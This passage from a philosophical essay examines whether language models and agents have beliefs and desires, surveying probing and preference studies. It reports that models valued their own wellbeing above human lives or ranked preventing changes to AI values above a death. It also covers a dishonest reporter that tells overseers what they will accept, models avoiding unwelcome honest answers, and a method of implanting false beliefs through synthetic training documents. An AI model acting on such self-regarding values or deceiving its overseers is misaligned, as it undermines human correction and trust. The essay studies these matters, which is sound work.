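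Long would say that any goals a machine generates still belong to its designers. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, answer that parents instil many of their children's goals, and those goals are still the children's own. They add that a language model can adopt a goal for itself. For example, ChatGPT can be shown a chess position, choose whether to play to win or to lose, and play accordingly. A critic may object that ChatGPT chose only because someone asked it to. Cappelen and Dever reply that we rarely have a separate reason for acquiring our interests either.

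Cappelen and Dever also argue that having something at stake is a result of wanting things, not a precondition for it, because a system that has goals does better or worse depending on whether it achieves them. They point out that a person's life may go better or worse after her death, as her projects succeed or fail, even though nothing then changes for her. Their view goes too far if it applies to every goal. An open window can prevent a thermostat from keeping a room warm, but it is hard to believe that this is bad for the thermostat. Sloman's reply doesn't depend on their claim, because a system could want something even if failing to get it did the system no harm.

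The argument from stakes is about desire, and it affects belief only if nothing can have beliefs without desires. Robert Stalnaker's account, which Cappelen and Dever quote, connects the two. On his account, someone who believes something tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if that belief and her others were true. But a desire, for Stalnaker, is only a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true, and a machine could have that without caring about the result. Someone who relies on this notion of desire to connect belief with desire can't then switch to a richer one to deny that machines have desires, and therefore beliefs.

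### The causal powers of brains

Searle's objection to machine minds concerns what brains do, so it doesn't depend on language or needs. He concluded from the Chinese room that running a program is not enough for understanding. His own view, biological naturalism, is that processes in the brain cause mental states, much as processes in the stomach cause digestion. A computer simulation of a stomach doesn't digest anything, and he argues that a simulation of a brain likewise needn't believe or want anything. He allows that a nonliving machine could have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denies that a program could supply those powers.

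Whether the comparison with digestion holds depends on what sort of thing a belief is. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers. If something is a belief because of what it does, then belief seems more like addition than like a storm. To resist this conclusion, Searle has to say which of the brain's powers a belief needs besides the power to do those things. Henrietta's case makes that harder, because her replacement parts do everything her nerve cells did to guide her actions.

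Anil Seth and Ned Block have recently defended biological views, but their arguments are about consciousness, not belief or desire. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth uses Searle's term "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He doesn't rule out a conscious machine, but he expects that it would have to be more like a brain or a living thing than present computers are.

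Seth mainly argues against the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. A digital computer works by applying rules to symbols, and only the order of the steps matters to the computation, not how long each one takes. Brains may depend on precise timing, electromagnetic fields and chemicals that spread through the tissue. A computer can simulate many such processes, but usually only approximately. Other biological functions, such as metabolism, require particular materials.

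Block, whose views were discussed on the podcast Mindscape, distinguishes a causal role from the physical mechanism that fills it. People who think the right computations are enough for consciousness assume that only the role matters. Block objects that the biological mechanisms that fill it in us might matter too.

Even if Seth and Block are right, a machine could have beliefs. Seth defines intelligence as what a system can do, includes reasoning and planning in it, and allows that some aspects of the mind could be computational even if consciousness isn't. Block's distinction also helps explain why belief might be different from consciousness. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role in guiding action, it doesn't matter whether nerve cells or chips fill that role.

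The biological case about consciousness is also incomplete. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that its supporters don't always make clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it should matter. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is more sympathetic to Seth but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected machines to become conscious within ten years and 70% by 2100. Their expectations don't show that Seth and Block are wrong, but nobody can simply assume that consciousness requires life.

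### Pleasure and consciousness

If beliefs and desires required consciousness, the biological case would rule them out in nonliving machines. Desire is most naturally linked to consciousness through pleasure. Someone who wants her team to win is usually pleased when it seems to be winning and unhappy when it seems to be losing. If a desire must be able to lead to such feelings, and machines can't have these feelings, then machines have no desires.

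Cappelen and Dever have three replies. The simplest is that some desires involve no pleasure. Dever, for example, wants to run yet another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done it. They borrow a list of typical features of desire from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, including acting to bring something about, taking pleasure in it, and noticing information that bears on it. If a state needs only enough of these features to be a desire, it could be one without involving pleasure.

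Another reply treats pleasure as a state that a desire produces and that then motivates action, whether or not it feels like anything. A machine could have such a state. Most people will say that pleasure has to feel good, and they are probably right. But then we can ask whether a desire needs the feeling or only the motivation that comes with it.

A woman who has lost all capacity for pleasure and displeasure through illness might still go to work to pay for her daughter's education, and look for a better job when her wages fall. It seems natural to say she wants her daughter to be educated. Someone might object that her desire survives from a time when she could feel, but then desire would depend on having once been able to feel, not on being able to feel pleasure now.

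The last of the three replies is the weakest. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if desires require felt pleasure, we should conclude that language models feel pleasure, because there is already good evidence that they have desires. A sceptic can argue instead that language models feel no pleasure and therefore have no desires. Which of them is right depends on whether the evidence that models have desires is better than the evidence that they feel no pleasure. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about people's feelings, so a model's apparent signs of enjoyment are weak evidence that it enjoys anything.

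The woman who can't feel pleasure is still conscious, and Searle thinks that belief and desire require consciousness. People have beliefs while asleep, but he answers that an unconscious state counts as a belief only if it could become conscious. His reason is that beliefs and desires present things in particular ways. A child who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, even though she would reach for the same glass in either case. Searle argues that only a link to consciousness could settle which she wants.

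McLaughlin and Rose think that a praying mantis has a mind but no consciousness, so there is nothing it is like to be one. This is a judgement and not a proof, but Searle's example can also be answered without mentioning consciousness. A chemist who wanted H₂O would take a bottle labelled "H₂O", while the child would leave it on the shelf. The billing agent could show a similar difference. Suppose the company's supplier is Northbank, and the company then changes supplier. An agent whose goal is to get the rates from Northbank will keep asking Northbank, while one whose goal is to get them from whoever the supplier is will ask the new one.

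## Whether present language models have beliefs

The company could test whether the billing agent keeps asking Northbank for the rates, and researchers run many tests of this kind on actual language models. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine and change its internal activity. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains what they would need to find in that activity to count it as representing a belief.

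Herrmann and Levinstein examine a language model's internal activity because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on a model. To learn whether Maria thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a model has no use for the dollar. They look for a feature of the model's activity that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. In their view, such a feature is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform and in use.

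### Four requirements

An accurate feature classifies sentences mostly correctly on topics that the model has had every chance to learn about. For example, it marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false, and does as well on many similar sentences. Accuracy is required because a model's true beliefs should help explain its success. But researchers can check accuracy only on questions with settled answers, and true answers to those questions also tend to have other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. An accurate feature might track one of those properties instead of truth.

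Coherence requires the feature to treat related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the sentence joining them with "and" as true, and it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a method of reading models' beliefs that was right about common facts more than 80% of the time. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

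A uniform feature works the same way for every topic. A feature isn't uniform if it marks truth in sentences about the sizes of numbers but not in sentences about the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly because investigators want to read beliefs about topics they haven't tested. A model that tracked the truth differently in each topic would still have beliefs in some sense, so a lack of uniformity is weak evidence against belief.

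The requirement of use comes closest to what Sloman and Block wanted to know about a machine's organisation. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the model's activity so that the feature marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the feature. If it still recommends the umbrella, the feature may carry information that the model does not use.

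### Reading activity and changing it

As a model processes a sentence, each layer's activations form long lists of numbers. Researchers read them with a probe, a separate and much simpler program that receives some of these numbers, but not the sentence, and has to judge whether the sentence is true. They train the probe on sentences whose truth they already know. A common kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability:

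probability of "true" = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

Suppose a model produced only two numbers for a sentence, 1.5 and 0.5 (real models produce thousands), and the trained probe's weights were 2 and −1. The score would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, which gives a probability of about 0.92 that the sentence is true. The weights define a direction, and the further the numbers lie in that direction, the higher the probability. To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers shift the numbers the opposite way. Subtracting the weights gives −0.5 and 1.5, which lowers the score to −2.5 and the probability to about 0.08. The researchers then let the model continue from the altered numbers and see whether its answer changes.

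Altering a model's internal activity matters because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of the network that learned from lists of Othello moves. A probe could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. But if the network had stored only the moves, a powerful probe could have learned the rules and worked out the board from them. When researchers changed the activity for a black piece into the activity for a white one, the network's moves changed to fit the new board, which is strong evidence that it was using the information.

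It is harder to find a representation of truth in a language model than a representation of a black piece on a game board. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards, but between the fourth and tenth layers they misclassified almost all negated statements. They may have been detecting whether words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together, which they do even in "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones.

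Other results support a fairly uniform feature. *Social Priors* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, together with their negations, and then applied it unchanged to 15 further-trained versions of the model. Given a true statement and a false one on new subjects, the probe scored the true one higher 94% to 100% of the time.

But the most uniform feature may not be the one a model uses most. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes both a general direction for truth and directions specific to particular subjects. Pushing a small Llama model's activity along most of the specific directions made its answers more truthful, while pushing it along the general one made them less truthful. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests directions by copying part of a model's activity as it processes one person into its processing of another,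 then checking whether its estimate of the second person's birth year moves to the first person's decade. Probes trained without regularisation, which discourages extreme weights, tended to pick out features that failed such tests. A high probe score is therefore a reason to test a feature by intervention, but it does not establish that the model uses the feature.

### From activity to attitudes

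Even a feature that passes an intervention test may show only which things a model represents. Chalmers discusses one that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. The feature became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. The feature seems to correspond to a concept of the bridge, but a concept isn't a belief. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the system could be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't.

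Chalmers therefore argues for "propositional interpretability", which explains a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Its ultimate aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record that the program has the goal of winning, assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and then forms the goal of making that move.

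Researchers have made some progress in moving from detecting concepts to detecting propositions. Chalmers describes a method that uses one probe for people's names, another for countries, and a third to find which name the model has linked to which country. Together, the probes can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy from a model's activity. Detecting a model's attitudes to propositions is harder. Researchers train a probe for truth on sentences they already know to be true or false, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals.

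The billing agent's activity presumably represented all three of its explanations for the errors at some point. A probe that detected only content would not distinguish the explanation the agent accepted from the others it considered. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to see what the agent did with each one, such as whether it relied on that explanation when it changed the table.

A belief also has to last when nobody is asking about it. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would hold its standing beliefs in its weights and its current judgements in its activations. Researchers have tried to change such beliefs by editing weights. After one edit, a model wrote that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome and that people who wanted to see it should fly there. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit affected more than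 one sentence, but it changed less than we would expect if a person had changed her mind.

### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a model false beliefs more thoroughly. They chose 24 false facts, some plausible and others absurd, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F) and that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they had language models write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried editing the weights directly and giving the model a persuasive prompt.

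They first checked how far each falsehood spread. For the cake example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents or given the persuasive prompt usually gave answers that fitted the false fact, though less often for the most absurd facts. Editing the weights directly was a poor way to produce such answers.

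The models trained on documents kept to the falsehoods under pressure more than the prompted models did. The researchers told each model that someone had just trained it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This barely weakened the trained models' adherence to the falsehood, but greatly weakened the prompted models'. In four-turn debates with another model that pointed out contradictions, the trained models mostly kept to their position and often argued back. But some of their beliefs varied with the task. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

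A standard truth probe classified most of the falsehoods as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt, so it didn't distinguish those a model would defend from those it would soon abandon. A stricter test, on a smaller model, used a probe that searched for any direction separating the implanted falsehoods from truths. The probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including three of the five about events before the end of the model's original training data. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may not disbelieve a falsehood even if a probe can detect it. Their artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

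In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model believe whatever fact they put in a labelled part of its prompt. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it on new facts. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

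The model may have learned to follow an unusual instruction without mentioning it. To check, Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity while it answered. The original model showed many more signs of such words when given a false fact than when given none, but the trained model processed false facts much as it did true ones. Its apparent beliefs still gave way under pressure more easily than those of models trained on a single fact. In a later experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not citing the prompt. This raised its scores, but they warn that the higher scores are harder to trust because they had trained the model on almost exactly what they were measuring.

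The oven code and the debates show what a model does with a fact in situations it hasn't met, so they are evidence about capability. The probes and the search for words such as "false" are evidence about organisation. Neither kind of evidence bears on the historical condition. Although the researchers implanted the beliefs by training, they tested only what the finished weights do, and the company's trained file and its chance duplicate would score the same.

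### One belief behind many answers

Language models often answer the same question differently when someone rewords it. A model might put the chance of an event at 60% and then turn down a bet that would be favorable at that probability. Chalmers thinks such inconsistency counts only against the particular beliefs it affects. A model that always gives the same wrong answer seems to have a false belief, while one whose answer depends on the wording probably has no stable belief on that matter, just as people lack stable beliefs about many things.

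Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how consistent models' answers are across prompts. They gave various models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They inferred a single number, *z*, from a model's answers to some of the prompts and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. They then tried to predict the model's answers to the other prompts from *z*.

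The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose a prompt tells the model to act if the probability is above a threshold *t*. Leaving out a constant for any general bias towards acting, Smolin and Wilder's formula is

odds that the model acts = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)ᵝ,

where *β* measures how closely the model's decisions follow its belief. If *z* is 0.6, its odds are 1.5, and if the threshold is one third, its odds are 0.5, so the ratio is 3. A model with a *β* of 5 would act with odds of 3⁵, or 243 to 1. With a *β* of 0.5 the odds would be only about 1.7 to 1, and the model would often fail to act on its own belief.

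For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in them. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. For the most capable models, the formula also worked well on subjects and kinds of decision that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

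This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models is a useful way to predict their behaviour, and on Dennett's view that is close to evidence that they believe things. It is evidence about what the models can do, not how they are organised internally, because a single number can summarise a model's answers even if no single internal state produces them. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change while it reasons, so two runs of the same network can come to hold different beliefs. So if the billing agent believes that the table is out of date, that belief more plausibly belongs to the run that has read the records than to the network as a whole.

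A model that gives the same answer however a question is worded may still change that answer under pressure. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five basic claims, including that two plus two is four and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. In some conversations they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends, then argued that friends should trust each other. In others they pressed it to admit that it had no real knowledge and so couldn't be sure. Some of the older models accepted that Barcelona was the capital. The newer ones sometimes held out longer, but the researchers still got models to reverse the claims or suspend judgment on them.

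They conclude that the models didn't hold these claims as core beliefs, which people protect even when they can't answer an objection. They don't conclude that the models had no beliefs, and their method wouldn't support that, since it searches for a conversation that gets a model to give up a claim and doesn't measure how often such conversations succeed. A model that agrees that Barcelona is Spain's capital may also be humouring the user. Researchers could check this by asking it, in the same conversation, where to send a letter to the Spanish government.

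Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain why what a model says can differ from what it believes. They imagine an AI weather reporter that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those, but they have no record of sunshine. An honest reporter would give its best guess about the sun, while a dishonest one would give the answer that the developers would judge correct. If both perform perfectly in training, feedback on their behaviour can't favour the honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on such feedback is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is never wrong. The dishonest reporter may still have a belief about the sun, which is a reason to look for beliefs inside a model as well as in its answers.

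### Only predicting the next word

In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against saying that language models know or believe things. A "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, he wrote, because all it does "at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". In 2023 he and his colleagues were more willing to use words such as "belief" for chatbots, as long as people take them to describe a role the system is playing. They made no strong claims about whether any mental states lie behind the role.

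Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how predicting words could lead a model to track the truth. It uses an artificial world in which each training example contains two claims. In most examples both claims are true, but in a few the writer is unreliable and random errors replace the right answers in both. A model can therefore predict the second claim more accurately if it detects whether the first is true. Models trained only to predict this text came to separate true claims from false ones internally, much as large language models do.

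Goldstein and Levinstein answer a related objection, that models succeed by memorising text and using shallow shortcuts. Othello has far too many possible positions for a network to memorise, and the effects of intervening on its apparent internal board would be hard to explain if it had no such board. They conclude that language models do represent the world. But they think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and in 2024 they found the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen that evidence for the most capable models, at least for choices that someone has asked them to make.

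Part of Shanahan's warning still holds despite these replies. A model that has had only pretraining might represent the Earth as round and still continue a flat-earther's essay by arguing that it is flat, because such essays continue that way. Its sentences would be a poor guide to any beliefs it had. This problem is much smaller in a model that developers have trained to answer questions correctly, though the conversations about Barcelona suggest that some of it remains.

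### Belief by degrees

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin proposes that we stop treating belief as all or nothing. He points out that human beliefs already vary widely. People hold political convictions for years, often with strong feelings, but they form and drop beliefs about where they left their glasses with little thought. Patients with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't reconcile this with their other beliefs about the world. The philosopher Andy Egan suggests that such delusions lie somewhere between belief and imagination.

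On Shevlin's view, a state can be more or less like a typical belief in several respects, such as how well it responds to evidence, how widely its owner uses it in reasoning, and how much feeling it involves. Language models have belief-like states about almost every subject people write about, and can combine these states to reach new conclusions. But many of the states they form during a conversation disappear when it ends, and the states may involve no feeling. Shevlin uses the same approach to answer the worry that chess computers would also count as believers. Their states concern only chess and play almost no part in wider reasoning, so grouping those states with human beliefs would explain very little.

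Treating belief as a matter of degree fits the experimental results better than a simple yes or no. The model trained on the cake documents used the false temperature in many tasks and defended it in argument, which closely resembles belief. A model that had only read the temperature in its prompt used it nearly as widely but soon gave it up, more like someone who has accepted an assumption for the sake of discussion. A model applied the false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another, which falls somewhere between belief and assumption.

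Those who hold a graded view still need to say which respects matter most. The billing agent's state about the exchange rates responds to evidence and guides both the repair and the message to accounts, but it may last only as long as the notes do, and it probably involves no feeling. Neither feeling nor long duration seems essential to belief, since people believe plenty of dull things about exchange rates without any feeling, and a clerk who forgot about the table by the next morning would still have believed that it was out of date.

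## Whether present AI systems have desires

A clerk who believed that the table was out of date but didn't care about the bills might have left it alone. To explain the repair, the staff must also say that the billing agent wanted the bills to be correct. Researchers have no ready list of what a model wants, so most start from its choices. A test that compares descriptions of a system as an agent and as a device may show that it is pursuing a goal, but its choices can also show how it ranks outcomes.

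### Reading desires off choices

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*. If an agent's preferences over a finite set of outcomes meet both conditions, a utility function can represent them by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 would do as well as 100, 2 and 1.

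In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to make the numbers more informative by considering choices between gambles. They added two more axioms. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it finds some gamble between *x* and *z* as good as *y*. Independence requires that if it prefers *x* to *y*, it also prefers a gamble that might yield *x* to the same gamble with *y* in place of *x*. An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

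Suppose the billing agent prefers correct bills today to correct bills next week, and prefers either to bills that stay wrong. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To place the middle one, the company offers the agent a slow repair that will certainly work by next week, or a quick one that works today with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the bills wrong for good. If the agent takes the quick repair whenever *p* is above 0.7 and the slow one whenever it is below, correct bills next week have a utility of 0.7. This figure predicts choices that nobody has offered yet. A plan with an even chance of correct bills today or next week has an expected utility of

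0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

A plan with an 80% chance that the bills are correct today and a 20% chance that they stay wrong has an expected utility of only 0.8, so the agent should choose the plan with even chances.

If an agent prefers having correct bills today to having them next week, next week to never, and never to today, no utility function can represent its preferences, because the utility of having correct bills today would have to be greater than itself. The agent would also be easy to exploit, since it would pay a small fee each time it swapped one option for another it preferred, and after three swaps it would be back where it started.

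An agent can have preferences that a utility function represents without having desires. A program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet has complete and transitive preferences, and a few more lines of code could make it treat gambles consistently too. But it picks "aardvark" over "zebra" without wanting an aardvark more, and it would never do anything to get one. A desire moves an agent towards an outcome, whereas a utility function only represents how the agent ranks outcomes. Having preferences that no utility function can represent doesn't rule out desires either, because people's preferences are sometimes circular and people still want things.

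### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether utility functions could represent the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders. Because the answers varied, they treated the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

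Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If *x* has a mean utility one unit higher than *y* and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. These models also valued gambles at close to the average utility of their possible results. When a question had no fixed options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the one with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing: GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and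 its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Their best evidence may be that models valued a situation partly for what it was likely to lead to, since wanting something usually involves wanting the means to it. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. But nearly all the evidence consists of answers to questions about imaginary situations, and the answers had no consequences. A person could answer just as coherently on behalf of a friend without sharing the friend's desires.

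How researchers set up such questions also affects the answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 similar outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

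Rewording alone does not explain these shifts. In a related test of how a Llama model ranked countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. Either way, the models' broad preferences seem fairly secure, but precise claims, such as that a model would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, may depend on how someone asked.

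### When a preferred outcome is the prize

If a model wants an outcome, it should be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices, and these utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each model did each task twice, as an entry in a competition. If the model won, the sponsor would fund something the model had ranked highly in one version, and something it had ranked low in the other. Other models then judged which piece was better without knowing the prize.

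The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models could have done better, because they produced the better piece 77% of the time when told how important it was to do well. Even calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" helped.

This suggests that the rankings were judgements about which outcomes are better, not desires that the models acted on. A defender could reply that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. But they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so what they read about the consequences made some difference. Their developers may, however, have trained them to hold back at any mention of harm. The experiment also measured only the quality of short texts. A person who badly wants to win a competition may not write a better essay either, but would probably do other things, such as check the deadline.

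In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work of similar length, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger for more capable models.

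The researchers also let the models write about anything they liked, and the models mostly wrote contemplative essays. When the researchers devised questions that would call for similar writing, nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to ones people had asked on Quora. This is better evidence of desire than a ranking of imaginary outcomes, because the same preference appeared when the models wrote freely and when they had to choose. Wang and colleagues point out that training doesn't obviously explain this preference, since developers reward models for useful work.

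Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

A habit could still explain much of this. Some models in Wang's study strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page. Excluding those models left no clear link between capability and consistency in choices between occupational tasks. To show that a model wants to avoid tedium, researchers would need to see it find new ways of doing so, such as passing the work to another program.

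### Agents with goals on file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents are much better candidates for desire than language models on their own. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a text file of its goals and observations. A language model selects the relevant entries, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it revises as things happen. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

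This agent wanted a party in Stalnaker's sense, since it was disposed to bring one about. Interpretationists such as Dennett would agree, because little besides a desire for a party connects its conversations that day. Some philosophers add that a desire directs attention, and the agents in Smallville do consult their goals when deciding which observations to attend to.

Representationalists can point to the agent's goal, an English sentence in its file that helps determine what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent meets Jerry Fodor's representationalist conditions for desire and that its language of thought is English. The theory that defines mental states by their roles in everyday psychology also implies that the agent has desires, because the engineers designed the entries in its file to play those roles.

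Other theories are less favourable. Psychofunctionalists may say that the agent's inner workings are too unlike ours for it to have desires, and anyone who thinks desire requires felt pleasure will want evidence that the agent can feel pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know visiting aliens had desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

The sentence "You desire to hold a party" in the agent's file is weaker evidence of a desire than it seems. It has only derived meaning, like the sentences in a book, and containing the word "desire" doesn't make it a desire. If an engineer moved the sentence to a list of the neighbour's desires and the agent stopped planning the party, this would show that what matters is how the system uses the sentence. The agent's varied and flexible efforts to arrange the party are therefore better evidence than the file.

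Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a marionette has no desires, though it too can look as if it wants something, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. For the same reason, they deny desires to characters whose every action a novelist works out. The billing agent differs from a marionette in this respect, because the employee who gave it the job wanted correct bills but had no thoughts about replacing the table of exchange rates.

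Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have stable dispositions to act. They still find it natural to describe coding agents in terms of desires, since these agents divide a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But users set the agents' goals, many agents keep no memory between sessions, and training may have given them competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of goals.

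The source of a goal seems the least important of these, since people also get many of their goals from others. Forgetting affects how long a desire lasts more than whether it exists. The patchwork is more worrying, because if a slight change in wording makes an agent pursue something else, it is hard to say that its actions were different means to one end. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

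They suggest that a model might have one stable goal behind its varied behaviour, such as pleasing the user. That would fit another of Wang's results, that models avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, but not the models' preference for leisure questions over the ones people actually ask.

### Who would have the desire?

Murray Shanahan and his colleagues explain the instability by comparing a chatbot to someone playing a role. In a game of twenty questions, the person answering chooses an object at the start. A chatbot may not have settled on any object, and if the user regenerates its final reply, it may name a different one that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, a chatbot that says it wants to survive may only be playing the part of a machine that wants to survive, just as an actor can play Macbeth without wanting the Scottish crown.

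But someone who plays a role can also have desires, as actors do. Cappelen and Dever criticise the inference from "it is an X" to "it is just an X", noting that Michael Jordan was a basketball player but not only that. The comparison with acting is also less persuasive when a system changes things outside the conversation. The billing agent replaced a real table, whereas Macbeth's ambitions have no effect beyond the stage. If an actor playing Macbeth spent several days planning how to remove his real rivals, we would conclude that the actor wanted them gone too.

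The objection does show that we need to say what has the desire. The weights are one possibility, but a system running the same weights can help a company collect a debt in one conversation and help the customer avoid paying it in another. The weights also do nothing until a program runs them. It makes more sense to attribute to the weights a tendency that appears in most conversations, such as avoiding tedious work.

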